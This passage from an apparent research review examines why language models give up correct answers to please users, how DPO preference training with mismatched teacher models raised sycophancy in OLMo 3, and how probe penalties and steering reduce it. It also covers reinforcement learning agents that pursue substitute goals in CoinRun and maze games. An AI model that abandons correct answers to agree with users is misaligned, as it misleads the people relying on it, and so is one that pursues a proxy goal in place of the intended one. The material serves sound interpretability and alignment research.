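This seems to conflict with Genadi and colleagues, who had little success steering MLP outputs. But they added a constant to those outputs, while Noël changed how strongly the matrix responds to its input, and these changes can have quite different effects, as in the toy example at the start. The edit does not show that the model kept believing its original answer, because weakening the model's response to every claim in the prompt could lower sycophancy just as much.

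### The updating account

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose that the model gives too much weight to the user's claim as evidence. If so, the model's internal estimate of the truth has changed, and the model is not withholding anything.

Researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on questions the models had answered correctly without help. They added an endorsement of a plausible wrong answer to each prompt and varied its source. The models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user somewhat more often than an unnamed third party. They were more likely to adopt an answer from a source with a higher stated record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually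 chose the source's.

The researchers also varied who would see the answer. In one condition the user would see it and could respond, and in the other only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. Separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer and could act on it.

This is evidence against the models trying to please the user in the moment. It does not rule out a habit of agreeing, learned in post-training, that could persist with no one to please. The prompts in both conditions also stated that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have reduced any attempt to please.

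To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They chose weights that supported sycophantic answers and avoided those that mattered for ordinary ones. Sycophancy fell, and general performance stayed close to normal. But the models also became less responsive to experts, references and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake.

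When the researchers chose 1,000 weights using only examples with reliable sources, about a third were also in the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different sycophancy examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviors therefore share part of a mechanism.

### The measurement that would separate the accounts

When the model changes its answer, its internal estimate of the probability that the first answer is true stays high on the override account and falls on the updating account. Shapira and colleagues did not measure this estimate, so their results support the updating account but do not establish it.

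A probe could measure the model's estimate on questions where it gives in to the user. The probe's training examples would need to include right and wrong claims by the user, and right and wrong outputs from the model. Otherwise the probe might learn to detect the user's claim or the answer the model is about to give, as some probes did in the models trained to be wrong for "Bob". The probe would also have to distinguish the true answer from the model's first answer. Chen and colleagues found attention heads that encoded the right answer after the user asked "Are you sure?", but in their data the right answer was always the one the model had just given.

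*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides the closest existing evidence. In twelve models, many of the attention heads that distinguished true from false statements also distinguished right from wrong user opinions. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised agreement with false opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed (69% to 70%). The shared heads had apparently been reducing the model's agreement with false opinions.

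Pandey concludes that the models detect the error and agree anyway. But the comparison averaged over all prompts with wrong opinions, and Gemma had disagreed with the user on most of them. The signal could be strong when a model disagrees and weak when it agrees, which would fit the updating account. Comparing the signal between those two groups of prompts would test this.

The right repair depends on whether the model's internal estimate that its answer is correct stays high after the user disputes it. If the estimate stays high, a change to the readout could make the model act on it, and a monitor could compare it with the output. If the estimate falls, a monitor has no hidden disagreement to find, and the repair has to change how much the user's claim affects the estimate.

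### Whether models represent the user's expertise

How far a claim should move a model depends on how reliable its source is. Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives the right answer, A, a probability of 70% and B a probability of 15%. A source then names B. If the source is right with probability r and its errors are spread evenly over the other options, the claim multiplies the odds of B against A by

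3r / (1 − r).

If r = 0.5, the factor is 3 and the odds of B become 0.64 to 1, so A is still more likely. If r = 0.9, the factor is 27 and the odds become 5.8 to 1, so switching to B is reasonable. A model that does not represent the user's reliability cannot treat these cases differently.

Wang and colleagues report a representation failure, concluding that the models they tested do not encode a user's expertise. Users in their prompts introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts. In the extended version of *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), for example, one beginner is a "Novice in High-school Statistics", while an expert might be a professor. The stated level changed each model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4%. In Llama's last layer, the activations for the three levels overlapped, and the cosine similarities between their averages ranged from 0.90 to 0.997.

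The cosines are weak evidence for this. The researchers subtracted the overall average before comparing the three levels with prompts that contained an opinion but no description of the user. When three of four groups lie fairly close together, subtracting the average puts the fourth on the opposite side, which pushes the cosines among the three toward +1 and their cosines with the fourth toward −1. The cosines therefore show that the levels differ less from one another than from prompts without a description.

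The researchers trained no probe, and they looked for expertise only at the last layer. A probe at earlier layers might well distinguish a novice from a professor, since the prompts use different words. In that case the models would have the information and fail to use it, which is a readout failure.

The models that Shapira and colleagues tested did respond to a source's stated accuracy, so this failure does not occur in every model or for every kind of reliability. Where it does occur and the probe finds no representation of the user's expertise, training needs examples in which that expertise predicts whether the claim is right. If the probe does find one, a smaller change to how the model uses it may be enough.

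### Base models and alignment tuning

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues reported in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026) that models' susceptibility to misleading cues comes mostly from alignment tuning, their term for post-training. They counted how often these cues made a model give up a right answer. The cues included users' opinions, irrelevant facts and invented earlier answers.

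| Model family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

The base models other than Qwen almost never abandoned a correct answer. Their activations also contained only weak traces of the cues' effect. In OLMo 2, most of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

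*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) shows why this comparison is misleading. Most base models rarely answer correctly when a prompt uses the chat format, so they have few right answers to give up. In plain text, which both base and post-trained models can read, most base models often followed the cues. On questions that both versions of a model answered correctly, post-training significantly reduced how often models gave way in four of six families. It raised the rate in OLMo 2 from 33% to 43%, but this increase was not significant when the researchers scored the generated text.

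Post-training makes the behavior appear in chat. Llama's base model gave way more often after fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with misleading cues. Its rate was then at least as high as that of a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. A final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of misleading cues in 12 of 13 comparisons.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also found that base models often abandon right answers when a user disputes them. The rates rose further by the end of post-training, but preference training was not the main cause. It added 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3 and nothing in SmolLM3.

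So the July claim that base models are barely susceptible does not hold up. Preference data can teach sycophancy, as an experiment with OLMo 3 in the next section shows, but cleaning that data alone would leave much of the problem in place. Developers need to test a model after each stage of training, in a format it can use at that stage.

### Several forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy may also need more than one fix. Chen and colleagues compared a user who names a wrong answer with one who only asks "Are you sure?", and found that only four of the ten most important early heads were the same in both cases. When the user described the wrong answer instead of naming its letter, eight of the ten stayed the same.

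*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving way on facts with adopting a user's opinion on a contested question. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on the factual cases also detected the opinion cases, with an AUROC of 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was only 0.61, although a probe trained on opinion cases reached 0.92. The researchers trimmed each reply to the part that best showed whether the model gave way, and the probes used the activation at the end of that part, so some of the difference could still come from how each model words its agreement.

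The steering results support the same conclusion. The two steering directions were similar in Gemma (cosine 0.84) and nearly perpendicular in Llama (−0.11). In Llama, Baez and colleagues reduced opinion sycophancy to 14% with one combined direction and to 7% with two separate ones. Factual sycophancy fell to 11% and 9%, respectively.

The same heads can contribute to different forms of sycophancy, even when those forms use different directions. In three of the models in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, patching the same eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the wrong answers caused by four types of cue. Pandey found that agreement on opinions used many of the same heads as agreement on false facts, but along a nearly perpendicular direction. Editing the shared heads might therefore reduce several forms of sycophancy at once, including some that an edit to one direction could miss.

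Shapira and colleagues' edit to shared weights had no consistent effect on excessive praise or on validating a user's moral views.

### Reducing sycophancy while keeping useful corrections

A model could pass every test of this kind by never changing its answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore also measured how often models accept good advice, using suggestions, half of which were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. But Opus 5 adopted only 27% of the suggestions from credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts and steering that reduced agreement with users also tended to reduce agreement with credible sources.

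In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, reducing Gemma 2 2B's attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth of its original level removed 75% of the errors added by wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy added by correct ones. Lowering the weight on the user's view in the toy example similarly helps only when the user is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues expect that separating sycophancy from useful updating will take targeted training. The training data would need both right and wrong objections, with varying support. If every objection were wrong, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring them all.

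Making the model more confident does not reliably stop it from giving way when a user disputes a correct answer. In 13 settings where steering changed the model's confidence and kept its accuracy high, steering had no consistent effect on this behavior.

Reasoning before answering helped more, especially when the model could work out the answer again from the question. With reasoning, Tülu 3 8B gave up its correct answer 10% of the time on arithmetic, down from 84%, but on questions that depend on stored knowledge the rate fell only from 92% to 64%.

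## Sycophancy learned in preference training

Preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in most of the models traced stage by stage so far. OLMo 3 is a partial exception, because one form of sycophancy more than doubled at that stage. Its developer, Ai2, published the individual training examples, so researchers could look for the cause and then compare several remedies.

### How preference training works

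Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, recalls that it took developers until that autumn to find data and settings that worked, after which many open models adopted it. For a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, training minimizes

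−ln σ(β[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the expression in brackets grows. Doubling the probability of the chosen reply adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to that expression, and so does halving the probability of the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the terms for the two replies, so a mediocre reply can be useful as the chosen one if the rejected one is worse.

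Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe a model that scored 76.0% on school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning it directly on data from weak models lowered the score to 46.4%, while DPO on weak-model data raised it to 81.5%.

OLMo 3's developers relied on this effect. In 125,000 of their roughly 260,000 pairs, the chosen reply comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected reply from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse replies from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are longer conversations. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the contrast within pairs is critical. When the developers first switched to better models for both replies, the results were no better than with the previous generation's data. One developer's account, Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, also says the model learns more from the difference between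 the replies than from the quality of the chosen one.

### A rise that single examples do not explain

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7B version of OLMo 3 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. A user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer in 12.5% of cases before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 31.6% after it. After reinforcement learning, the final training stage, the rate was 33.0%.

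The large rise during DPO occurred only when users objected without naming another answer. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it, so the rate had almost no room to rise. On three other sycophancy benchmarks, *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that DPO raised OLMo 3's scores by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Agreement with users' opinions rose much more in the final training stage, from 81.8% to 93.5%.

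The preference data contain almost no examples of this behavior. Only 4% of the pairs are conversations with several turns, and Blank and colleagues found a user correcting a fact in just 11 of those. In all 11, both replies did what the user asked. Fel and colleagues searched the data for sycophancy with a judge model, which flagged under 1% of the examples. More of the flagged replies were rejected than chosen.

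Blank and colleagues used a broader search that counted any reply agreeing with a position the user had expressed. Their judge labeled 5.93% of chosen replies and 6.41% of rejected ones as agreeing. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, that reply was chosen 10.6% of the time. Taken one at a time, the examples therefore slightly favor disagreeing with users who are wrong.

### How the choice of teachers matters

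Blank and colleagues propose that the sycophancy comes from the difference between the two models that wrote the replies, which they call teachers. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. DPO moves the student toward traits that are more typical of Qwen3-32B than of Qwen3-0.6B, which could include traits that no single pair of replies displays.

To test this, they kept the prompts, generated new replies with other pairs of teachers, and trained OLMo 3 again from the same starting point of 12.5%. The table shows some of the results, with each teacher's own rate in brackets.

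| Teacher for chosen replies | Teacher for rejected replies | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

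Over 15 such pairs, the logarithm of the ratio of the teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate (R² = 0.76). The student in the first row gave in almost three times as often as Qwen3-32B, the teacher of its chosen replies, so it did more than copy that teacher. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 to imitate the chosen replies in the official data, without the rejected ones, its rate rose only to 21.3%. Six other methods that contrast two kinds of reply raised it to 32.4–44.5%.

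Larger models are often more sycophantic, so the student might instead be learning from a difference in general ability. The OLMo 2 pairs help to separate the two explanations because the smaller model is the more sycophantic one. Using its replies as the chosen ones gave the student the higher sycophancy rate, as expected if the teachers' sycophancy is the cause. Other rows fit this explanation less well. The student's rate rose to 21.9% with the two Llama teachers, even though their own rates are similar, and fell to 6.6% with Qwen3-4B as the slightly more sycophantic teacher. The teachers' sycophancy seems to be a large part of the cause, but probably not all of it.

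The best evidence comes from a second model, Tülu 3 8B, whose developers had used a judge to select replies from a pool of models. Tülu's rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues repeated the training on the same prompts with replies from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy as a remedy. This may lose some of the benefits of DPO if it also reduces the contrast in quality. The loss can be large. Reversing the two Qwen teachers nearly eliminated sycophancy, but accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the model often failed to state an answer within the length limit.

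### Comparing the remedies

Fel and colleagues looked for a way to train on the same preference data without making the model more sycophantic. A perfect remedy would keep all of DPO's benchmark gains with no increase in sycophancy. Lowering the learning rate reduces both the sycophancy and the gains because the model learns less overall, so a remedy is useful only if it offers a better tradeoff than that.

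| Remedy | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out 30,000 pairs | Data | Little better than a lower learning rate |
| Inoculation prompting | Prompts during training | Little better than a lower learning rate |
| Changing the reward for each example | Objective | Little better than a lower learning rate |
| Steering during training | Activations | Moderate improvement |
| Penalizing reliance on sycophancy | Objective, using activations | Sycophancy near its earlier level, benchmark gains kept |

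Filtering preference data reduced compliance with harmful requests but did little for sycophancy. During DPO, OLMo 2 7B had started to comply with harmful requests it previously refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reduced this by using a probe to find and remove the responsible preference pairs. Blank and colleagues put the reduction at 63% with 30,000 pairs removed. They tried the same method on sycophancy, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs did not help. Fel and colleagues used a better direction to select the pairs and reduced sycophancy by a small but statistically significant amount.

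The amount of data needed to produce the behavior explains why. The student's rate was 14.3% with 10,000 random pairs from the two Qwen teachers, 27.3% with 50,000, and 31.1% with 75,000, which is about the same as after DPO on the full dataset. If each pair contributes a little, a filter has to discard most of the data to make much difference, and that would also remove much of what DPO teaches.

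Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behavior, in the hope that the model will associate the behavior with that instruction and behave normally once the instruction is removed. Like changing the reward for individual examples, this seems to need examples that show the behavior. Fel and colleagues suspect that this is why such methods failed here.

Steering during training doesn't need such examples. It adds the sycophancy direction to the model's activations during training, so fitting the training data requires less change to the weights in that direction. The direction is no longer added when the model is in use.

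Fel and colleagues used the same reliance penalty on the bird classifiers. Here it applies to the preference margin, which is how strongly the model favors the chosen reply over the rejected one. The model can still learn to prefer better replies, but it is penalized when that preference depends on the sycophancy direction. The direction came from the difference between average activations for replies that give in and replies that hold firm. In a separate steering test, the best version of the direction could move the rate of giving in anywhere between 0% and 90%, while a random direction never lowered it below 43%.

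The penalty worked well only when it multiplied the slope of the score by the activation's own coordinate along the direction. Versions that shuffled that coordinate or added noise to it did little better than a lower learning rate, although those versions had worked on the bird classifiers. The successful version also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with penalty strengths between 0.1 and 1. The 32B result is less certain because DPO had made that model only slightly more sycophantic, so there was less to prevent.

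### What stayed readable

In one training run with the penalty, the AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A linear probe refitted during training separated the two kinds of reply perfectly throughout.

The probe could have earned its perfect score just by recognizing an apology, because the test replies came from a handful of templates, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" and "I stand by my answer", and the probe read the activations for those words. The test does not measure whether a probe can detect that a model is about to give in before it has written anything, which would be more useful for monitoring. Because the test is so easy, even the modest decline in the original direction's performance is a warning to anyone who plans to keep using an old probe after training.

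### Was it a readout failure?

OLMo 3 had answered all the test questions correctly, and its right answer was still in the conversation when the user objected. Accuracy on the full set of questions rose slightly with DPO, from 56.3% to 57.5%, so DPO had not damaged the model's knowledge. The penalty prevented most of the new sycophancy without adding any facts or new examples. These results fit a readout failure, in which DPO taught the model to stop following information it had.

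However, neither study tested whether the model still represented its first answer as correct after the objection. If the objection changed the model's internal estimate, as in the updating account of sycophancy, the penalty may have worked by preventing that change.

Fel and colleagues also located the repair by copying layers from the penalized model into the ordinary DPO model. Copying a single layer recovered at most 20% of the reduction in sycophancy, but copying five consecutive layers recovered up to 76%, and benchmark accuracy stayed within 0.6 points. The gains came from the layers leading up to layer 17 of 32, where the penalty acted. Copying single layers from above layer 17 recovered nothing. So if the boundary between encoder and readout is at layer 17, the penalty repaired the encoder. The failure is a readout failure only if the boundary is earlier and the fault is in how the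 middle layers combine the first answer with the user's objection.

The test questions also cannot show whether the penalized model is better at judging objections, because its first answer was always correct. The penalty was not meant to remove the sycophancy the model already had before DPO, when it almost always accepted a wrong option that the user named.

Using a probe as a penalty against sycophancy is an older idea, and it has support from another group. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, published such a method, announced in CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). The comparison of remedies on OLMo 3, however, comes only from Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company that is building related training techniques into a commercial platform. Another group could repeat the comparison with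 the published data and add the remedy that Fel and colleagues left out, which is to choose teachers that are about equally sycophantic.

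## Agents that pursue the wrong goal in games and mazes

Goal misgeneralization is easiest to study in simple games, where researchers can choose the goal and then move it. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin.

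In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. The reward was correct throughout, unlike in reward hacking. But going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward in training, so the reward didn't favor learning one over the other. The bird classifiers' training data had the same ambiguity when every background matched the bird.

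Koch and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. As this share rose, the agents less often went to the end of a test level without getting the coin. The researchers plotted these rates without giving the numbers, but a reader who commented on the team's blog post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated that the rate fell about threefold at 2%. The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when the coin's position varied in training.

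### What the behavior leaves open

An agent could run past the coin because its network does not detect coins in unfamiliar places, which would be a representation failure. Or the network could detect the coin, but the detection could have no effect on the agent's moves, which would be a readout failure. The agent can take the same path through the level in both cases.

Reaching the coin is weak evidence that the agent seeks it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a *CoinRun* agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It reached the coin in 59.1% of them, but a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right reached it in 55.5%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles.

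An agent's behavior can also mislead us about what it detects. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star, as if it were pursuing color rather than shape. In a similar test with a yellow gem and a red line, some agents seemed to go by shape instead. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced these choices to the color channel each agent happened to use to detect its goal. An agent's preference between a green line and a red line, which differ only in color, predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

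### Looking inside the CoinRun agent

The CoinRun network can conveniently be split into representation and readout. Its lower layers turn the game image into activations, which feed two readouts, the actor and the critic. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow, which helps train the actor.

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues analyzed an agent trained on the ordinary game. They found a feature that seemed to detect coins, and the critic seemed to assign value to them. jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved, and found that it generally no longer raised the critic's value estimate. Several features still responded to coins, but some responded to coins together with buzzsaws or colored ground. The network was sensitive to the coin, but the researchers could not tell exactly how.

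Hilton pointed out in a comment on the post that the coin could affect the critic's output less either because the lower layers detect it less strongly or because the upper layers give it less weight. Hilton thought it was probably both, which would make the critic's error partly a representation failure and partly a readout failure. The researchers had also used a slightly different version of the game for the test levels, so the coin's position was not the only change.

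Koch and colleagues later compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same lower layers.

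None of this shows whether those layers contain the position of a moved coin. A probe trained on levels with coins in many places could test that. A stronger test would be to freeze the lower layers and train a new actor on such levels, much as Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their bird classifiers.

Either test should look for the coin's position rather than for "the goal". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that an agent's internal states need not fully encode its goal, because the environment partly defines that goal. In the training levels, for example, an agent that keeps moving right can reach the coin without representing either a coin or a goal.

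### A maze agent that detects the cheese

The evidence is better for an agent that searches mazes for cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region of the maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

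In about 5,200 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was near the corner or near the square where the paths separated. The straight-line distance from that square to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for walking distance, although only walking distance affects how soon the agent can get there. A formula based on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

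About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that corresponds to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels were active where the cheese was. They tested these channels by replacing the activations with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

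The effect was much smaller when averaged over every square of a maze. Patching from a maze with randomly placed cheese changed the move probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 randomly selected channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The position of the cheese may matter mainly at a few squares where the agent has a real choice.

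The researchers could also use the channels to redirect the agent. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also carry information about it.

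Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector" for each maze by subtracting the activations without cheese from the activations with it. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector from the activations while the agent moved made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese. It often behaved as if the maze had no cheese.

A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its position in the first maze. This suggests that the vector represents cheese at a particular place. If it represented a general attraction to cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was.

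These results show that the network represents the cheese's position and that this information influences its moves. So when the agent passes up the cheese, the likely explanation is a readout failure, in which its tendency to head for the corner outweighs the cheese's influence. The patching results support this, because the agent usually still headed for the top right when the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right. But the cheese signal could also be weaker in the mazes where the agent ignores the cheese. Comparing the 11 channels between those mazes and the ones where it reaches the cheese would test this.

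Adding the cheese vector, which roughly doubles the signal at the agent's starting square, did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese. Doing so should have helped if the readout only gave the cheese too little weight, as multiplying the evidence did in the toy example at the start. The researchers also made a vector for the top-right corner. Adding it drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less drawn there. Steering with these vectors could therefore make the misgeneralization worse in two ways, but neither of the opposite changes corrected it. The later layers probably do something more complicated than adding up two weighted cues.

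### A language model that finds its way across a grid

Unlike the maze agent, which had to learn its goal from rewards, a language model can read its goal in the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square by the shortest route. At each step, the model saw the whole grid as text and chose to move up, down, left or right. On 7×7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15×15 grids.

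The researchers wanted to know whether the model made wrong moves because it had an inaccurate map of the grid. They trained probes on activations from just before the model began to reason. Each probe used an activation and a cell's coordinates to predict whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A nonlinear probe was right for about 70% of cells overall and 75.7% on 11×11 grids, where a linear probe was right for only 39.1%. The nonlinear probe often labeled several neighboring cells as the goal, but its top prediction was less than two steps from the true position on average, even on the largest grids.

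The comparison does not support Arghal and colleagues' conclusion that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. The linear probe computes a cell's "goal" score by adding a term from the activation to fixed multiples of the cell's two coordinates. The activation term is the same for every cell in a grid, so the probe has almost no way to put the goal in different places in different grids. It would do badly even if the model encoded the goal's coordinates linearly. A fairer test would train a linear probe to predict the goal's coordinates directly.

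They then checked the model's moves against the map decoded by the nonlinear probe, with the agent and the goal each placed in their most likely cell. The last column below shows how many of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map.

| Grid | Moves right on true grid | Moves right on decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
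| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

Suppose the goal is five columns to the right of the agent in the same row, with no walls nearby. The only optimal move is right, but the model moves up. If the probe puts the goal one row too high, the shortest route on the decoded map takes one step up and five steps right, in any order. Moving up is then optimal on the decoded map, so the error counts toward the 57.9%. Arghal and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the model followed an inaccurate map, which would be a representation failure.

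But the probe can also make mistakes, so some wrong moves would look correct on the decoded map even if the model's own map were perfect. Suppose the probe misplaces both the agent and the goal by one step, each in a random direction. In the example above, the decoded goal would then be higher than the decoded agent with probability 5/16, so about 31% of such upward moves would look correct by chance. If both positions were off by two steps, the figure would be 39%. Even a map unrelated to the true grid would make about half of all wrong moves look correct when there are few walls, because two of the four moves are usually optimal.

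Chance could therefore explain much of the 57.9%, but perhaps not all of it. In grids with few walls, 82% to 88% of the wrong moves would have been correct if the decoded map were accurate, well above what these calculations predict. In the most maze-like grids, the figure was 37%.

If the model followed an inaccurate map and the probe read that map correctly, the model's moves should fit the decoded map better than the true grid. But the table shows that they fit it worse on average. On 15×15 grids, 60.1% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were correct on the decoded map, while 61.1% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were correct on the true grid.

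Arghal and colleagues suggest that the fit was worse because they had reduced a blurry map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, more of the model's moves were right on the decoded map than on the true grid. But adding candidates makes more moves count as right, regardless of what the model represents. A useful control would be to blur the true positions by the same amount and see how many wrong moves then count as right.

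Patching did not show that the model uses the decoded map. The researchers took pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, then copied activations from one run to the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the positions of the grid itself, but copying all layers at once always did. This may be because the same information is available in several places, including the reasoning the model has just written. The experiment does not show that the model's errors come from an inaccurate map.

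The model also showed a weakness that resembles goal misgeneralization. The prompt stated the correct goal, but when the grid contained a key and no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training taught the model to associate keys with progress in games.

### More varied training levels

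The simplest remedy for goal misgeneralization is to include training levels in which the intended goal and the substitute goal lead to different moves. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent then learned to reach coins anywhere in a level, including places where no coin had appeared in training.

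The maze networks also needed some variety in the cheese's position during training to pursue it elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks, placing the cheese in top-right regions that ranged from a single square to 15×15. Mini and colleagues found that the networks trained on the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region, but the others sometimes did.

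Designers may not know which substitute an agent will learn. In another game from Koch and colleagues, an agent used keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it did not need. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying.

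### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way to find useful levels automatically. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's own score:

regret = best possible score − agent's score.

Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner scores 1 on 99% of levels and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.99. Ordinary training maximizes the average score, so it puts little pressure on this agent to change. But the agent's regret is 1 on each of the rare levels.

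In minimax regret training, a second program, the adversary, chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest. The agent trains on those levels until its regret is low on all of them. Choosing levels by low score alone would work less well, because the adversary could pick levels where no agent can score highly.

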